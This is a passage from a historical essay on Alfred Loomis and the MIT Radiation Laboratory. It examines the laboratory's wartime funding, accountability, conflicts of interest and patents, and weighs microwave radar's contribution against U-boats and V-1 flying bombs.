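A cheque to MIT or a supplier in the autumn of 1940, a letter promising to cover a contract, or a record of repayment would settle the matter. No such document supports the claim as Conant and Philanthropy Roundtable make it. Baxter names the private backers of 1941 and the sums they promised, but does not include Loomis. That counts against a large advance, because an official historian willing to thank Rockefeller had no reason to leave out the chairman of the committee.

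Loomis could still easily have covered small expenses, such as a rushed order, a train fare or a dinner for recruits, without anyone recording them in the government's accounts. He was rich, impatient and used to paying for things on the spot. Conant may also have confused the laboratory with the work that came before it. Loomis had paid for microwave research at MIT in 1939 and for the klystrons at Tuxedo Park in 1940. Some of the same MIT engineers then joined the Radiation Laboratory, so in a looser sense his money helped to start it.

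Other private institutions' help is easier to confirm. Bush gave the NDRC offices in the Carnegie Institution's building in Washington, and Jewett offered space at the National Academy. Research Corporation, a foundation that supports science, says in *Research Corp MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) that it set up a subsidiary called Research Construction Company in 1941. The subsidiary ran a model shop for the Radiation Laboratory until January 1946. Model shops build early working versions of equipment before a manufacturer takes over. The foundation may not have paid for what the shop made, since the government could have reimbursed it as it did MIT.

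### The million-dollar guarantee of July 1941

The best evidence that private money supported the Radiation Laboratory comes from eight months after it opened. The government's financial year ended on 30 June 1941, and Congress was late in passing some of the appropriation acts for the next one, so for a time the laboratory had a growing staff and no certain way to pay them.

According to Baxter, the executive committee of MIT's trustees agreed to underwrite the salaries of the laboratory's key men up to half a million dollars. When it seemed this might not be enough, Karl Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., the philanthropist and Standard Oil heir, who agreed to underwrite another half million. Together the two promises came to more than twice the laboratory's first contract.

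Underwriting a cost means promising to pay it if nobody else does. Baxter writes that money from Congress was soon available, but he doesn't record whether MIT or Rockefeller had to pay anything in the meantime or, if they did, whether the government repaid them. The most natural reading is that they spent little or nothing, but his account is also consistent with MIT having met a payroll or two that July.

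The guarantee was probably useful even though it was never used. Some of the physicists had expected to go home within a year, and by July they and their universities would have been making plans for the autumn. Without a promise of September's salaries, the laboratory might have lost people it could not replace. Baxter thought the NDRC's main shortage throughout the war was of skilled people rather than money, so a short gap in funding could have done harm out of proportion to the sum involved.

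The reason there was any gap is less obvious. The fund of June 1940 remained legally available for another year, and Congress had since voted the president a new emergency fund for 1942. Roosevelt could presumably have allotted more to the NDRC from either fund. He may have already committed the money elsewhere, or officials may have expected the regular appropriation any day and not wanted to make a second arrangement for a few weeks. Baxter attributes the trouble only to the delay in Congress.

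Private backers stood ready to pay because Congress had not yet acted. This episode comes closer to the popular story than any other in the laboratory's history, although the names and the year are different. By July 1941 the government had been paying for the laboratory for months, and the backers were protecting it against a late government payment. Loomis had taken a different risk in 1939, when he put money into a kind of radar that the Army and Navy had given up.

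### The OSRD goes to Congress

On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8807, which created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) inside the Executive Office of the President. Bush became its director, and the NDRC continued under it with James Conant of Harvard as chairman.

The main change under the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the addition of development. The NDRC had paid for research, but according to the Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards*, it had neither the authority nor the funds to carry the results into development and production. It could pay physicists to prove that a radar set worked on a laboratory roof, but then depended on the Army or Navy to pay for turning it into something a pilot could use. With the OSRD, Bush could build working models and show them to the services. He also took over military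 medicine, which had been outside the NDRC's scope.

The OSRD would also get its own appropriations from Congress, instead of allotments from the president's emergency funds. The National Academy of Sciences lists these direct appropriations, the OSRD's independence, and the scale of its contracting among the features that were unprecedented in federal support for science. The aeronautics committee had received its own appropriations for years, so the new step was giving them to an agency that paid outside scientists to develop almost every kind of weapon.

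The change was hard to avoid because the work was growing too fast for the president to keep paying for it from the June 1940 fund. The NDRC spent about $6 million in its first financial year and about $40 million in the next. That $40 million was more than half of the cash in the fund, which had to cover every kind of defence emergency.

The president could also easily stop funding that was at his discretion. The Academy learned this in 1945, when it set up a board to continue military research after the war. The board was to be funded by the War and Navy Departments. Harold Smith, the budget director, objected that a private body would be directing weapons research without being responsible to any part of the government, and Roosevelt wrote to both departments barring them from transferring any funds to it. By then Bush was telling Congress that a research organisation "must have direct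 access to Congress for its funds", although five years earlier he had set aside his own draft bill to save time.

Roosevelt created the OSRD by executive order, and Congress consented by voting the money. Congress had not created the NDRC either.

The date of that first vote is uncertain. Baxter's remark that the July emergency was short suggests that the OSRD had money from Congress within weeks. But *An Act Making supplemental appropriations for the national defense* (1941), which became law on 25 August, provided nothing for the OSRD by name. It did give the Army's Signal Corps another $347 million and the Naval Research Laboratory another $565,000, plus money for new buildings at the laboratory. On 22 September the president and the Budget Bureau asked Congress for money for the OSRD in the bureau's *Supplemental estimate of appropriation, Office for Emergency Management, fiscal year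 1942* (1941).

The safest date for the OSRD's first specific appropriation is the second half of 1941, because the facts fit two sequences of events. Congress may have given the OSRD some money in July, perhaps through its parent agency, the Office for Emergency Management in the president's office, and the September request was for more. Or the September request may have led to the first appropriation, in which case Baxter's "soon" means about three months. The word "supplemental" doesn't show which happened, because officials used it for any request made after the main budget.

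### What members of Congress knew

When members of Congress voted for the emergency fund in June 1940, they could not have known that it would pay for a microwave laboratory. Bush had shown Roosevelt his plan for the NDRC only the day before the bill became law, and the Americans would not see the cavity magnetron until September. Congress had agreed to let the president spend the money on unforeseen needs and report afterwards. His report was not due until 30 June 1942, so the Radiation Laboratory could operate for more than nineteen months before the law required him to disclose the spending behind it.

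Congress loosened the rules further in August 1941, when it allowed the president to spend up to $2.5 million of his new emergency fund without itemised records and to report only the total. Nothing connects this money with radar, but it shows that members were willing to approve large sums without details. In the same act, Congress was much stricter with the military. It required the secretaries of war and the navy to file a list of every contract worth more than $10,000, with the names of the contractors and negotiators, and to explain any contract they had awarded without competitive bids. It did not require this of Bush, whose agency signed its own contracts.

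The September request for the OSRD ran to two printed pages, which cannot have contained much about individual projects. Members of the appropriations committees may well have heard more in hearings, some of them closed, but most members of Congress were voting to give the agency a set amount of money.

In March 1944, The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reported that Congress had not cut Bush's budget of $135,982,500, which was about twenty-one times the NDRC's first allotment. By then the agency had produced more than 200 weapons and modifications that the public had not heard about. Congress was plainly satisfied with Bush, but its approval is weak evidence that members had weighed radar against other uses of the money.

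Bush seems to have thought this normal. In his 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, he wrote that the president, the armed services and their civilian advisers could know about secret weapons then under development, but that congressmen, like writers and editors, could not.

### Three kinds of spending

Loomis could buy klystrons with his own money, without a vote by Congress. Roosevelt could draw on a fund that Congress had already voted, without its approval for the specific project. The OSRD's own appropriation required Congress to agree to support that agency. The table shows when each kind of money began to pay for the work that led to the Radiation Laboratory.

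| Source of money | What it paid for | When | What Congress had voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis's private funds | Microwave studies at MIT and the klystron radar at Tuxedo Park | From 1939 to autumn 1940 | Nothing, and no vote was necessary |
| President's emergency funds | NDRC contracts, including $455,000 for MIT | From October 1940 | A general defence fund, on 13 June 1940 |
| Appropriation for the OSRD | The Radiation Laboratory, among many other projects | From the second half of 1941 | Money for the OSRD |

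The periods in the table overlapped somewhat. Loomis was still paying for work at Tuxedo Park after becoming chairman of a federal committee, and the Navy had used a funding increase from Congress for microwave experiments as early as 1935. The guarantee of July 1941 falls between the last two rows.

About a year and a half passed between Loomis's first spending on microwaves and the government's contract with MIT. Congress took up to another year to vote money for the agency in charge, the OSRD. Conant is right that Congress came in afterwards only if she means that vote, because public money was available before the laboratory opened. Even the vote was not late by the standards of the war, since the president's request reached Congress eleven weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into it.

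## Who held Loomis and his committee to account?

No official supervised Loomis's private radar work, and hardly any federal law applied to it. Once he was helping to spend public money, he answered to Karl Compton, Vannevar Bush and the other members of the NDRC. Several were his friends, and several ran institutions that received NDRC contracts. They controlled costs and inventions fairly well but did little about conflicts of interest in choosing contractors. Congress had voted the money without examining individual projects, so it was badly placed to police those conflicts itself.

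### A private citizen with a radar set

The law that came closest to Loomis's work was a patent act passed by the U.S. Congress. It took effect on 1 July 1940, the summer when his group was driving its truck around the golf course. The act allowed the commissioner of patents to order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and to withhold the patent, if he thought publishing it might harm "the public safety or defense". An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent, but one who obeyed and offered the invention to the government could later sue for payment if the government used it.

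The commissioner's power began only when somebody applied for a patent. Loomis could build and test whatever he liked as long as he didn't apply, and Alvarez's list of Loomis's patents includes none for the radar set. For most of the private stage, the commissioner lacked even this power because the 1917 version of the law had lapsed after the First World War, according to Gross (2019) in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*. Congress added prison terms of up to two years and fines of up to $10,000 in August 1941, when Loomis's set had already been scrapped. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders by the end of the war, and radar was among the fields most affected.

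Two other laws had some bearing on private military work. The Neutrality Act of 1939 required people in the business of making or trading in listed weapons to register with the secretary of state, but Loomis sold nothing. The Communications Act of 1934 required a licence to operate a radio transmitter, and every radar set contains one. It is unclear whether Loomis had a licence. Either way, licensing was meant to stop stations interfering with one another, and it did not make anyone responsible for asking whether Loomis should be developing radar.

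Compton and Bush knew about the work, and Bush already held a federal post, but neither had authority over Tuxedo Park. From mid-1940 the government had a body responsible for microwave radar, the Microwave Committee, but Loomis chaired it. PBS Wisconsin's film describes him preparing to report to Washington that he had failed to find a strong enough transmitter. Alvarez mentions no outside review.

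This lack of supervision did no obvious harm. A one-watt set that could not measure distance was not dangerous, and the Army and Navy had better ones. Loomis's plan to find money for Fermi's chain reactor would have been more serious, because Congress did not regulate private atomic work until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

During the Depression, Senate hearings examined the profits Loomis had made as a banker around the time of the stock market crash, but no substantive charges followed. Congress responded to Wall Street's failures with new laws on selling and trading securities, just as Loomis was leaving the business. Because Compton had chosen him for his wartime post, the appointment did not require the Senate's approval, and senators had no occasion to question him again.

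### The secretary of war's cousin

Henry Stimson, whom Alvarez calls Loomis's favourite cousin, became secretary of war in July 1940, at about the time Loomis's committee first met. The Army would be one of the main buyers of any radar the committee developed, so its chairman now had private access to the head of the department that would buy it. In April 1942 Stimson also appointed Edward Bowles, the committee's first secretary, as his expert consultant on radar, so two of his radar advisers had come from the same eight-man committee.

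There is no sign that Loomis made money from this connection. The greater risk was that Stimson would hear too few opposing views, and that an officer with doubts about microwave radar would hesitate to argue with the secretary's cousin. But the Army had given up on such short waves years before, so if Stimson had relied only on his own department, he might have heard little in favour of microwave radar.

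Loomis's part in the atomic bomb programme was even less formal. Alvarez describes him as "in effect Stimson's minister without portfolio" to its leading scientists, meaning he had influence but no department or official duties. He was an old friend of four of them, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer. Loomis kept a hotel room in Washington throughout the war, partly so he could see Stimson at short notice. Alvarez believed that the trust between Loomis and his cousin Stimson largely explained why the project met so few administrative obstacles.

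Alvarez is almost the only source for this, and he says the role had appeared in print only in an obituary he wrote. He was a close friend of Loomis giving his opinion, and there are other explanations, since the project had the president's support, a very high priority and a forceful general in charge. When Stimson set up a committee in 1945 to advise him on the bomb, he appointed Karl Compton and Bush but not Loomis. Loomis was probably a useful go-between with little say in the main decisions. But if Alvarez is right about his influence, nobody could have held him to account for it, because he had no post from which anyone could remove him.

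### Companies on both sides of the table

The conflicts of interest in radar were easier to see, because the people involved held formal positions.

| Person | Public role | Connection with a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Chairman of the Microwave Committee | Trustee of MIT, from an uncertain date |
| Karl Compton | Head of the NDRC division above the committee | President of MIT |
| Frank Jewett | Member of the NDRC | Head of Bell Laboratories |
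| Edward Bowles | Secretary of the Microwave Committee | MIT engineer whose group Sperry had paid |
| Bown, Willis, Beal, Metcalf and Hutcheson | Members of the Microwave Committee | Employees of Bell, Sperry, RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse |

Compton dealt with his conflict of interest by staying out of the formal decision to put the laboratory at MIT. This was proper, but it left Bowles and Loomis to take part. Alvarez lists Loomis, without dates, as a life member of MIT's board and a trustee of the Carnegie Institution, which would have run the laboratory under the proposal to put it at Bolling Field. If Loomis held both seats in October 1940, he had ties to two of the three main candidates. He was also, at some point, a trustee of Research Corporation, whose subsidiary ran the laboratory's model shop.

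MIT did very well out of the decision. It received $106.8 million in OSRD research contracts, nearly all of it for the Radiation Laboratory. This was about 23 per cent of the agency's research spending. Nobody could have foreseen such a sum from a first contract of $455,000. Compton's reluctance to host the laboratory also makes it hard to believe he steered the choice towards his own university.

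The companies are a harder case. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1944 that the OSRD's research contracts were on a "no profit-no loss" basis, on the assumption that firms should profit from production. This kept companies from overcharging for research, but it also gave them a good reason to want the work. The armed services spent about $1.35 billion on equipment designed by the Radiation Laboratory, more than eight times the cost of the NDRC's whole radar research programme. A company whose engineers had handled the magnetron in the autumn of 1940 had an early advantage in competing for those orders.

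The committee's members served without government pay, and their defenders rightly say that they gave up a great deal of time. But serving unpaid was different for Loomis, who lived on his own fortune, than for the five company men, whose employers presumably kept paying their salaries. Loomis did not need radar profits, and his one large holding on record in 1940 was in an electric utility. The company men, whatever they thought of their public duty, worked for firms that stood to gain from radar.

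Loomis seems to have kept the companies at arm's length when it mattered most. According to PBS Wisconsin, several of them wanted to take over the magnetron work, but he turned them down and chose to set up a separate laboratory. When the laboratory needed parts, he called representatives of five large manufacturers to his New York apartment and asked them to bid. Jennet Conant says in the film that they hoped to have a month to submit bids, but Loomis demanded the bids by the end of the week and the parts within thirty days. There was some competition, but only among the firms he had invited, and a public official would not normally have run the bidding from home.

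Having five rival companies on the committee was partly a safeguard, since each had reason to object if another got special treatment. They had no such reason to protect companies without a seat, but the committee and its successor did not exclude them. Raytheon, which had no seat, became one of the largest makers of magnetrons, and a manufacturer of car locks supplied parts for the metal pipes that carry microwaves. By the end of the war, 39 companies had held research or development contracts under Loomis's division, though the original five had the advantage of starting first.

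### Who owned the inventions?

The OSRD used two standard patent clauses. Under the "long form", a contractor could keep its inventions but had to let the government use them free of charge. Under the "short form", the government owned them. The Radiation Laboratory worked under the short form, so neither MIT nor its physicists could claim the inventions they made there at public expense. Companies generally preferred the long form because they brought their own patents and know-how and did not want to give up improvements to them.

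Joint work made patent ownership hard to sort out. Lawrence told *Fortune* in 1946 that Loomis's prestige and persuasiveness had "helped break the patent jams" holding up radar, which suggests that Loomis had been settling disputes whose parties included members of his own committee. ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal*, an interview with a physicist who joined the laboratory in 1942, mentions a "scramble for patent rights" after the war. The historian Larry Owens, in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994), a study of how the OSRD managed its contractors, thinks the OSRD's most serious patent dispute may have been with Raytheon. In November 1947, almost two years after the laboratory closed, patent questions were still keeping 260 OSRD contracts open.

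Loomis's own patent shows where the rules were unclear. He proposed the LORAN navigation system in 1940 as chairman of a federal committee. According to *Loran*, a volume in the Radiation Laboratory's technical series, the laboratory then developed the system for aircraft and the Navy's convoys, and about seventy stations were transmitting by the end of the war. The public paid for all of this. On 28 April 1959 the Patent Office granted Loomis a patent on a "Long Range Navigation System".

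The short-form clause bound MIT, so it did not obviously cover Loomis, who was not on MIT's staff. The patent shows that he was the legal inventor but not that he kept the rights, because inventors often sign their patents over to someone else. Alvarez does not say whether Loomis did so, and he mentions no royalties. Merchant ships had begun to use LORAN soon after the war, and an American patent then lasted seventeen years from the grant, so an owner could have charged for its use until 1976. If Loomis had given the patent to the government, it would have protected the public against anyone else who claimed the idea.

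Wartime secrecy cannot explain the whole delay until 1959. Gross reports that the Patent Office lifted most of its secrecy orders in November 1945. A longer-lasting order or a rival inventor's claim might explain the rest.

### Kilgore's objection and Bush's reply

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, objected that large companies and a handful of leading universities received most of the government's research money, and that people from those same institutions were deciding where it went. From 1942 he proposed bills for a federal science agency that would spread the work more widely and keep the patents for the public.

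The figures for radar support him. In 1944 the OSRD had about 205 industrial organisations and 124 academic institutions as contractors, according to The Harvard Crimson. But the Radiation Laboratory alone received 65 per cent of the $156.9 million that the OSRD spent on radar research, which left about $55 million for all other radar contractors.

Much of this concentration was deliberate, since the British had advised putting the work in one large laboratory. Spreading a few hundred physicists across twenty states would probably have produced worse radar. Kilgore's argument is stronger about the period after the war, because the favoured companies and universities came out of it with trained staff and years of experience that the public had paid for. In the U.S. Senate (1961) hearings on patent policy, Lee Loevinger of the Justice Department was still making a similar case. He said that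 the industries closest to military production showed signs of permanent concentration in a few dominant groups, and he repeated the attorney general's 1947 recommendation that the government keep every invention it had paid for.

Bush answered Kilgore in a letter of December 1945, which Owens quotes. Bush wrote that a research contract is unlike any other government contract because neither side knows in advance what the findings, methods or cost will be. The government therefore cannot write specifications, take competitive bids or demand a bond that the contractor would forfeit if it failed. The contractor fulfills the contract by applying its skill to the problem and reporting the results, and the government pays whether or not the research succeeds.

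Bush had a point about prices, but that does not justify letting a company's employees help choose the projects and contractors. If the government cannot compare prices, it relies more on the judgement of the people choosing, so their independence matters more. His argument also does not apply to all of the committee's spending. Loomis had asked for bids on components, so bidding was evidently possible for hardware.

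Owens instead criticises the contract system. He argues that it let Bush mobilise quickly because a small office in Washington could manage research while private institutions carried it out. But other agencies could use similar contracts, and after the war these multiplied beyond anyone's control. Bush had wanted civilians to keep central oversight of military research, and Owens thinks Bush's own method helped to defeat that aim. By the beginning of 1946, about a quarter of the OSRD's remaining programme had passed to the armed services, most of it to the Navy. This is a criticism of the system rather than of Loomis, whose committee had kept one large laboratory under civilian direction throughout the war.

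Congress's attention was uneven even after the fighting had stopped. In the U.S. Senate (1945) hearings on science legislation, the head of the OSRD's medical research appeared one October morning before two senators, and the presiding senator remarked that they were "a little short on committee attendance".

### Bills, buyers and a closing date

Loomis's superiors gave him a great deal of freedom. Formally, his committee made recommendations to the NDRC, which from 1941 made its own recommendations to Bush, who reported to the president. The NDRC's report on radar lists representatives of the Army and Navy and the commissioner of patents among the NDRC's members, so the services and the official in charge of secrecy orders could at least see what was going on. But Bush wrote in his forewords to Baxter's history that Roosevelt had not interfered, and that the OSRD's success had depended on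 "extreme decentralization and great autonomy of individual units". Bush meant this as praise, but that autonomy also meant that Loomis's superiors rarely overruled him.

Control of spending was more effective. MIT worked at cost, so the main thing left to negotiate was overhead, the share of general expenses, such as buildings and administration, that a university could charge to a contract. According to Owens's notes, an outside reviewer reported to the OSRD on his visit to MIT in March 1942, and Compton wrote to the agency three days later. MIT kept a 50 per cent overhead rate on its smaller contracts but had to negotiate ceilings on what it could recover, and the two sides settled the final amounts only at the end of the war. Compton was still a member of the NDRC, so he was again on both sides of the negotiation, but the agency evidently did not grant everything MIT asked for.

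The armed services provided the best check on the quality of the work. They did not have to buy what the laboratory designed, and its staff often had to argue hard before the Army or Navy would order a new set. A radar that crews could not use would have remained a prototype. Loomis could order a small number of sets without the services' support, as he did with landing radars they had said they did not want, but large orders needed their agreement.

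The laboratory was also temporary. In June 1945 its director, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Loomis about its future. Owens notes that one argument for keeping it open was that five hundred men under thirty would otherwise lose their draft exemptions all at once. The laboratory closed at the end of the year anyway. The OSRD shrank from a peak of about a thousand paid and four hundred unpaid staff to fourteen people by November 1947. According to Conant in the PBS Wisconsin film, Loomis turned down important government jobs after the war and withdrew from public life.

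## How much did Loomis's work matter to the war?

Loomis mattered far more to the war as chairman of a federal committee than as the owner of a laboratory. Microwave radar made a large difference, especially against submarines and flying bombs, though never on its own. The Radiation Laboratory designed most American microwave sets, but Britain had its own sets. The private radar work at Tuxedo Park made very little difference. The subtitle of Jennet Conant's biography calls the Loomis Laboratory a "Secret Palace of Science That Changed the Course of World War II", but this would be true only if the private work was decisive for the Radiation Laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory for microwave radar, and microwave radar for the war.

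### Eight weeks on a roof

The Radiation Laboratory's staff gave themselves until 6 January 1941 to get a pulsed ten-centimetre radar working. They assembled it in a wooden hut on the roof of an MIT building and switched it on two days early, less than eight weeks after their first meeting. Within minutes, the radar picked up echoes from buildings across the Charles River in Boston.

An aircraft had room for only one antenna, so the physicists needed a ten-centimetre version of the duplexer, the antenna-sharing switch that Robert Page had invented for the Navy's longer waves. The outgoing pulse could burn out the crystal that detected the echoes, so the switch had to protect the crystal and then reconnect the receiver within a few millionths of a second. Each microsecond of delay hid targets in another 150 metres ahead of the aircraft. A team under Jim Lawson, a radio amateur, put a klystron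 between the antenna and the receiver as a buffer. The arrangement worked on 10 January, and the director, Lee DuBridge, telegraphed Washington that they had "succeeded with one eye".

Detecting aircraft took another month. According to Baxter, the Microwave Committee was holding a gloomy meeting in Washington on 7 February when someone telephoned to say that the set had at last followed a small plane. On 10 March the staff flew a set for the first time, in a B-18 bomber with a clear plastic nose that let microwaves through. They took it over water on 27 March, with the British adviser Edward Bowen on board, and detected ships as well as aircraft. At the New London submarine base in Connecticut, they detected surfaced submarines three miles (5 kilometres) away. The committee had ordered a radar for night fighters and had not asked for one to hunt submarines.

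In June the laboratory sent a set to England for comparison with a British night-fighter radar. The two performed about equally well, so after seven months the laboratory had caught up with the British. The American set had a stronger transmitter but a less sensitive receiver.

The armed forces received no microwave equipment for operational use in 1941, according to *Radar*, a 1945 government report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. By the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, however, the Navy had longer-wave radar on its key ships and the Army had long-range warning sets in the field. The British had also used long-wave radar in the Battle of Britain, before the Radiation Laboratory opened.

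Alvarez cites Pearl Harbor as proof of the "dismal state" of American radar, but Baxter and Chance both point out that an Army set there detected the Japanese aircraft as they approached. The equipment worked, but people handled its warning badly.

### A hundred million dollars and a late start

Until Pearl Harbor, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. Instead it grew from 450 people to more than 1,700 that year and peaked at 3,897 in August 1945, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. Of MIT's $106.8 million in OSRD contracts, 94 per cent went on radar, so the laboratory cost the government about $100 million over five years.

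The staff of the MIT Radiation Laboratory designed or helped to design about 150 radar systems. Equipment they designed accounted for 48 per cent of the $2.8 billion that the United States spent on radar, and for most of the country's microwave radar. Other laboratories were also large. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reports that the Navy's radar section grew to 600 people and that the Army's Evans Signal Laboratory employed more than 3,000 at its peak. Lee DuBridge, the Radiation Laboratory's director, warned against exaggerating its part in the Allied effort.

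The laboratory's first attempt to get an airborne radar into production went badly. Its staff had expected to build a rough working model and hand it to a manufacturer to finish. But according to Alvarez, the company's engineers distrusted a design that was not their own and re-engineered everything. They finished so late, and the result was so heavy, that it never saw action. Baxter reports that Bell Laboratories nevertheless borrowed one of the laboratory's night-fighter sets in May 1941 to help it design a production model. A descendant of that model, the SCR-720, became the standard American night-fighter radar in 1943.

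Loomis responded by setting up a Transition Office with Rowan Gaither, who later became president of the Ford Foundation. The office chose a manufacturer before the laboratory had worked out a new design in detail. The company's chief engineer and a few assistants then came to MIT and helped design and test the set, so they went home to manufacture something they regarded as their own. Alvarez, a close friend of both men, calls the office a "spectacular success". Baxter gives some support for this, writing that from January 1943, when the radio company Philco sent engineers to MIT to help build a prototype, more and more manufacturers did the same.

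Early in 1942 Loomis also won an argument about how large the laboratory should be. DuBridge thought he needed about 3,000 people to see new radar sets through engineering, emergency production, installation and training. Some Microwave Committee members from industry objected that companies should do this work and that a university laboratory was not suited to it. Loomis argued that the staff had to follow their equipment into service, and the committee recommended making the staff several times larger.

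The laboratory's size also meant that its misjudgements could be more serious. Its biggest project, Cadillac, put a radar in an aircraft so that a fleet could detect low-flying attackers beyond the horizon. The project took about a fifth of the technical staff's time at its height in the summer of 1945. The first production system had arrived that March, too late to affect the war, but Cadillac led to the early-warning aircraft that air forces still use.

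### Radar and the U-boats

Allied aircraft already had 1.5-metre radar for finding submarines, but echoes from the sea often hid the target. In September 1942 the Germans began fitting U-boats with receivers that picked up the radar's waves. Those waves had travelled only one way, so they weakened with the square of the distance, whereas the echo returning to the aircraft weakened with the fourth power. A U-boat's crew could therefore detect the aircraft first and dive.

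German receivers could not pick up ten-centimetre waves, so an aircraft with microwave radar could approach at night or in cloud without warning. For months the Germans did not understand how the Allies were finding their submarines.

The Radiation Laboratory built some of the first airborne radar sets for hunting U-boats by hand. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours looking for U-boats and attacked only four. The laboratory then fitted ten B-18 bombers with microwave sets. On the night of 1 April, one of their crews detected a U-boat 11 miles (18 kilometres) away and bombed it, and the squadron claimed it as sunk. Another fourteen sets reached the British between August and December, in time for the fighting in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic from their French bases.

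The crisis came the following spring. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Hell's Highway* puts worldwide Allied losses in March 1943 at 108 ships, totalling 627,377 tons, so Baxter's figure of three-quarters of a million tons for the first three weeks alone must be too high. In May the Allies destroyed about forty U-boats, and on 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

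Radar alone cannot explain such a sudden change. Fisher, in *Numbers are Essential*, argues that the Allies won in May 1943 because they had far more ships and aircraft than in March. British escorts had carried ten-centimetre radar as standard since early 1942. In mid-March 1943, two convoys with well-equipped British escorts still lost more than twenty merchant ships, and the escorting warships sank no U-boats.

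Over the next few weeks the Allies raised the number of warships in the close escort groups from about 75 to 95 and added six new support groups, three of them with small aircraft carriers. They also increased the number of very-long-range aircraft from 18 to 35, but only ten of the new aircraft had ten-centimetre radar.

Fisher supports his case with a calculation by the British physicist Patrick Blackett, whose research group found that a U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of the convoy's perimeter. If a convoy doubles from thirty ships to sixty at the same spacing, its area doubles, but its perimeter grows by only about 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of two). Doubling the escorts from six to twelve therefore puts about 41 per cent more of them on each mile of perimeter, so a modest reinforcement could be enough to win a battle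 that would otherwise be lost.

Fisher's own account of the battle that began the May victories also shows what radar contributed. On 4 and 5 May, U-boats sank twelve ships from convoy ONS 5. Fog then blinded the German lookouts but not the escorts' radar operators, and by the end of the next day the escorts had destroyed five more U-boats. Without radar, the extra warships would have been searching blindly in the fog too. Aircraft with ASV III, a British ten-centimetre radar, sank seven U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay that month, according to Osprey Publishing's *Admiral Donitz's Very Bad Month*.

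The British naval historian Stephen Roskill ranked centimetre-wave radar above every other new weapon against the U-boats because it allowed attacks at night and in bad visibility. Dönitz also blamed science, writing in December 1943 that the enemy had made the U-boat war ineffective through superior means of detection, not superior tactics or strategy. But he had reason to prefer this explanation to one that faulted his own tactics, and he did not know that the Allies were reading many of his coded signals. The Allies kept this secret until the 1970s, and Baxter's 1946 history does not mention it either.

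Microwave radar was probably necessary for the Allied victory in the Atlantic in May 1943, but it doesn't explain what changed between March and May. The microwave sets that became standard on British escorts in early 1942 must have been British, because no American microwave set was in use when that year began. MIT's Radiation Laboratory added more equipment and some very good aircraft sets, but Britain already had the essential invention.

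### Guns against flying bombs

The Radiation Laboratory has a stronger claim to credit for the defence of London in 1944. Its SCR-584, a ten-centimetre radar housed in a trailer, aimed anti-aircraft guns. It used the conical scanning that Loomis had suggested in 1940, and motors kept the antenna pointing at the target without an operator's help. The staff first tracked an aircraft automatically on 31 May 1941. In Army trials the next February, a prototype located targets to within 0.06 degrees (about 10 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres) and about 20 yards (18 metres) of range. The Army ordered more than 1,200 sets that April, and manufacturers eventually built nearly 1,700.

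Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft with explosive warheads, at London in June 1944. The guns did badly at first. The British air commander estimated in a despatch in The Gazette that fighters were bringing down about 30 per cent of the bombs, and the guns and balloons together only 8 to 10 per cent. In mid-July the British moved the guns to the coast. *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* gives official figures for the weeks before and after the move. The percentages here are shares of the bombs the defenders observed.

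| | 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 16 July to 5 September 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs observed | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9%) | 1,199 (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 925 (32%) | 847 (22%) |
| Destroyed by balloons | 55 (2%) | 177 (5%) |
| Reached the London region | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

If the guns had kept destroying only 9 per cent of the bombs, they would have shot down about 340 in the second period instead of 1,199, leaving about 860 more for the fighters and balloons to stop. About two-thirds of the bombs that got past all the defences in those weeks reached London, so up to 600 more might have fallen there.

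The SCR-584 was one of several reasons for this. The gunners also had an electronic computer from Bell Laboratories, which predicted where the bomb would be when the shell arrived, and proximity fuses, tiny radio sets that exploded a shell when it passed close to its target. On the coast they had a clear field of fire over the sea. The V-1 was also an unusually easy target because it flew at a constant height, speed and heading. But the computer and the fuses would have been much less useful without the accurate positions that the SCR-584 supplied by day and night. Chance, who worked at the laboratory, calls the set essential to London's defence, and the figures support him on this point.

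Loomis also had a small part in the planning. Alvarez says Loomis sat on a committee that advised Stimson on German flying bombs and rockets and suggested this combination of weapons.

Microwave radar clearly affected the number of bombing raids on Germany, but its effect on the targets is less certain. The laboratory's H2X radar, which used three-centimetre waves, showed coastlines and towns through cloud. In November 1943 the American Eighth Air Force attacked Germany nine times, although the forecast that month was never good enough to justify aiming by eye. But about half the bombs aimed with H2X fell more than two miles (3 kilometres) from the target.

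### LORAN and its British relative

LORAN was the largest project at the laboratory to begin with an idea of Loomis's own. It is not radar, because nothing has to reflect the waves. The navigator times the gap between pulses from two shore stations. The pulses travel only one way, so each microsecond is worth 300 metres, instead of the 150 metres of a radar echo:

difference in distance = 300 metres × difference in arrival time in microseconds

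If two stations transmit at the same instant and a ship receives one pulse 200 microseconds before the other, the ship is 60 kilometres closer to the station whose pulse arrived first. All the points that fit that description form a hyperbola, a curve on which the difference between the distances to two fixed points is constant. A second pair of stations puts the ship on another hyperbola, and the ship is where the two curves cross. The pairs can share a station, so three stations are enough. Navigators had charts with the hyperbolas already drawn and labelled with their time differences, so they did not have to calculate any of this.

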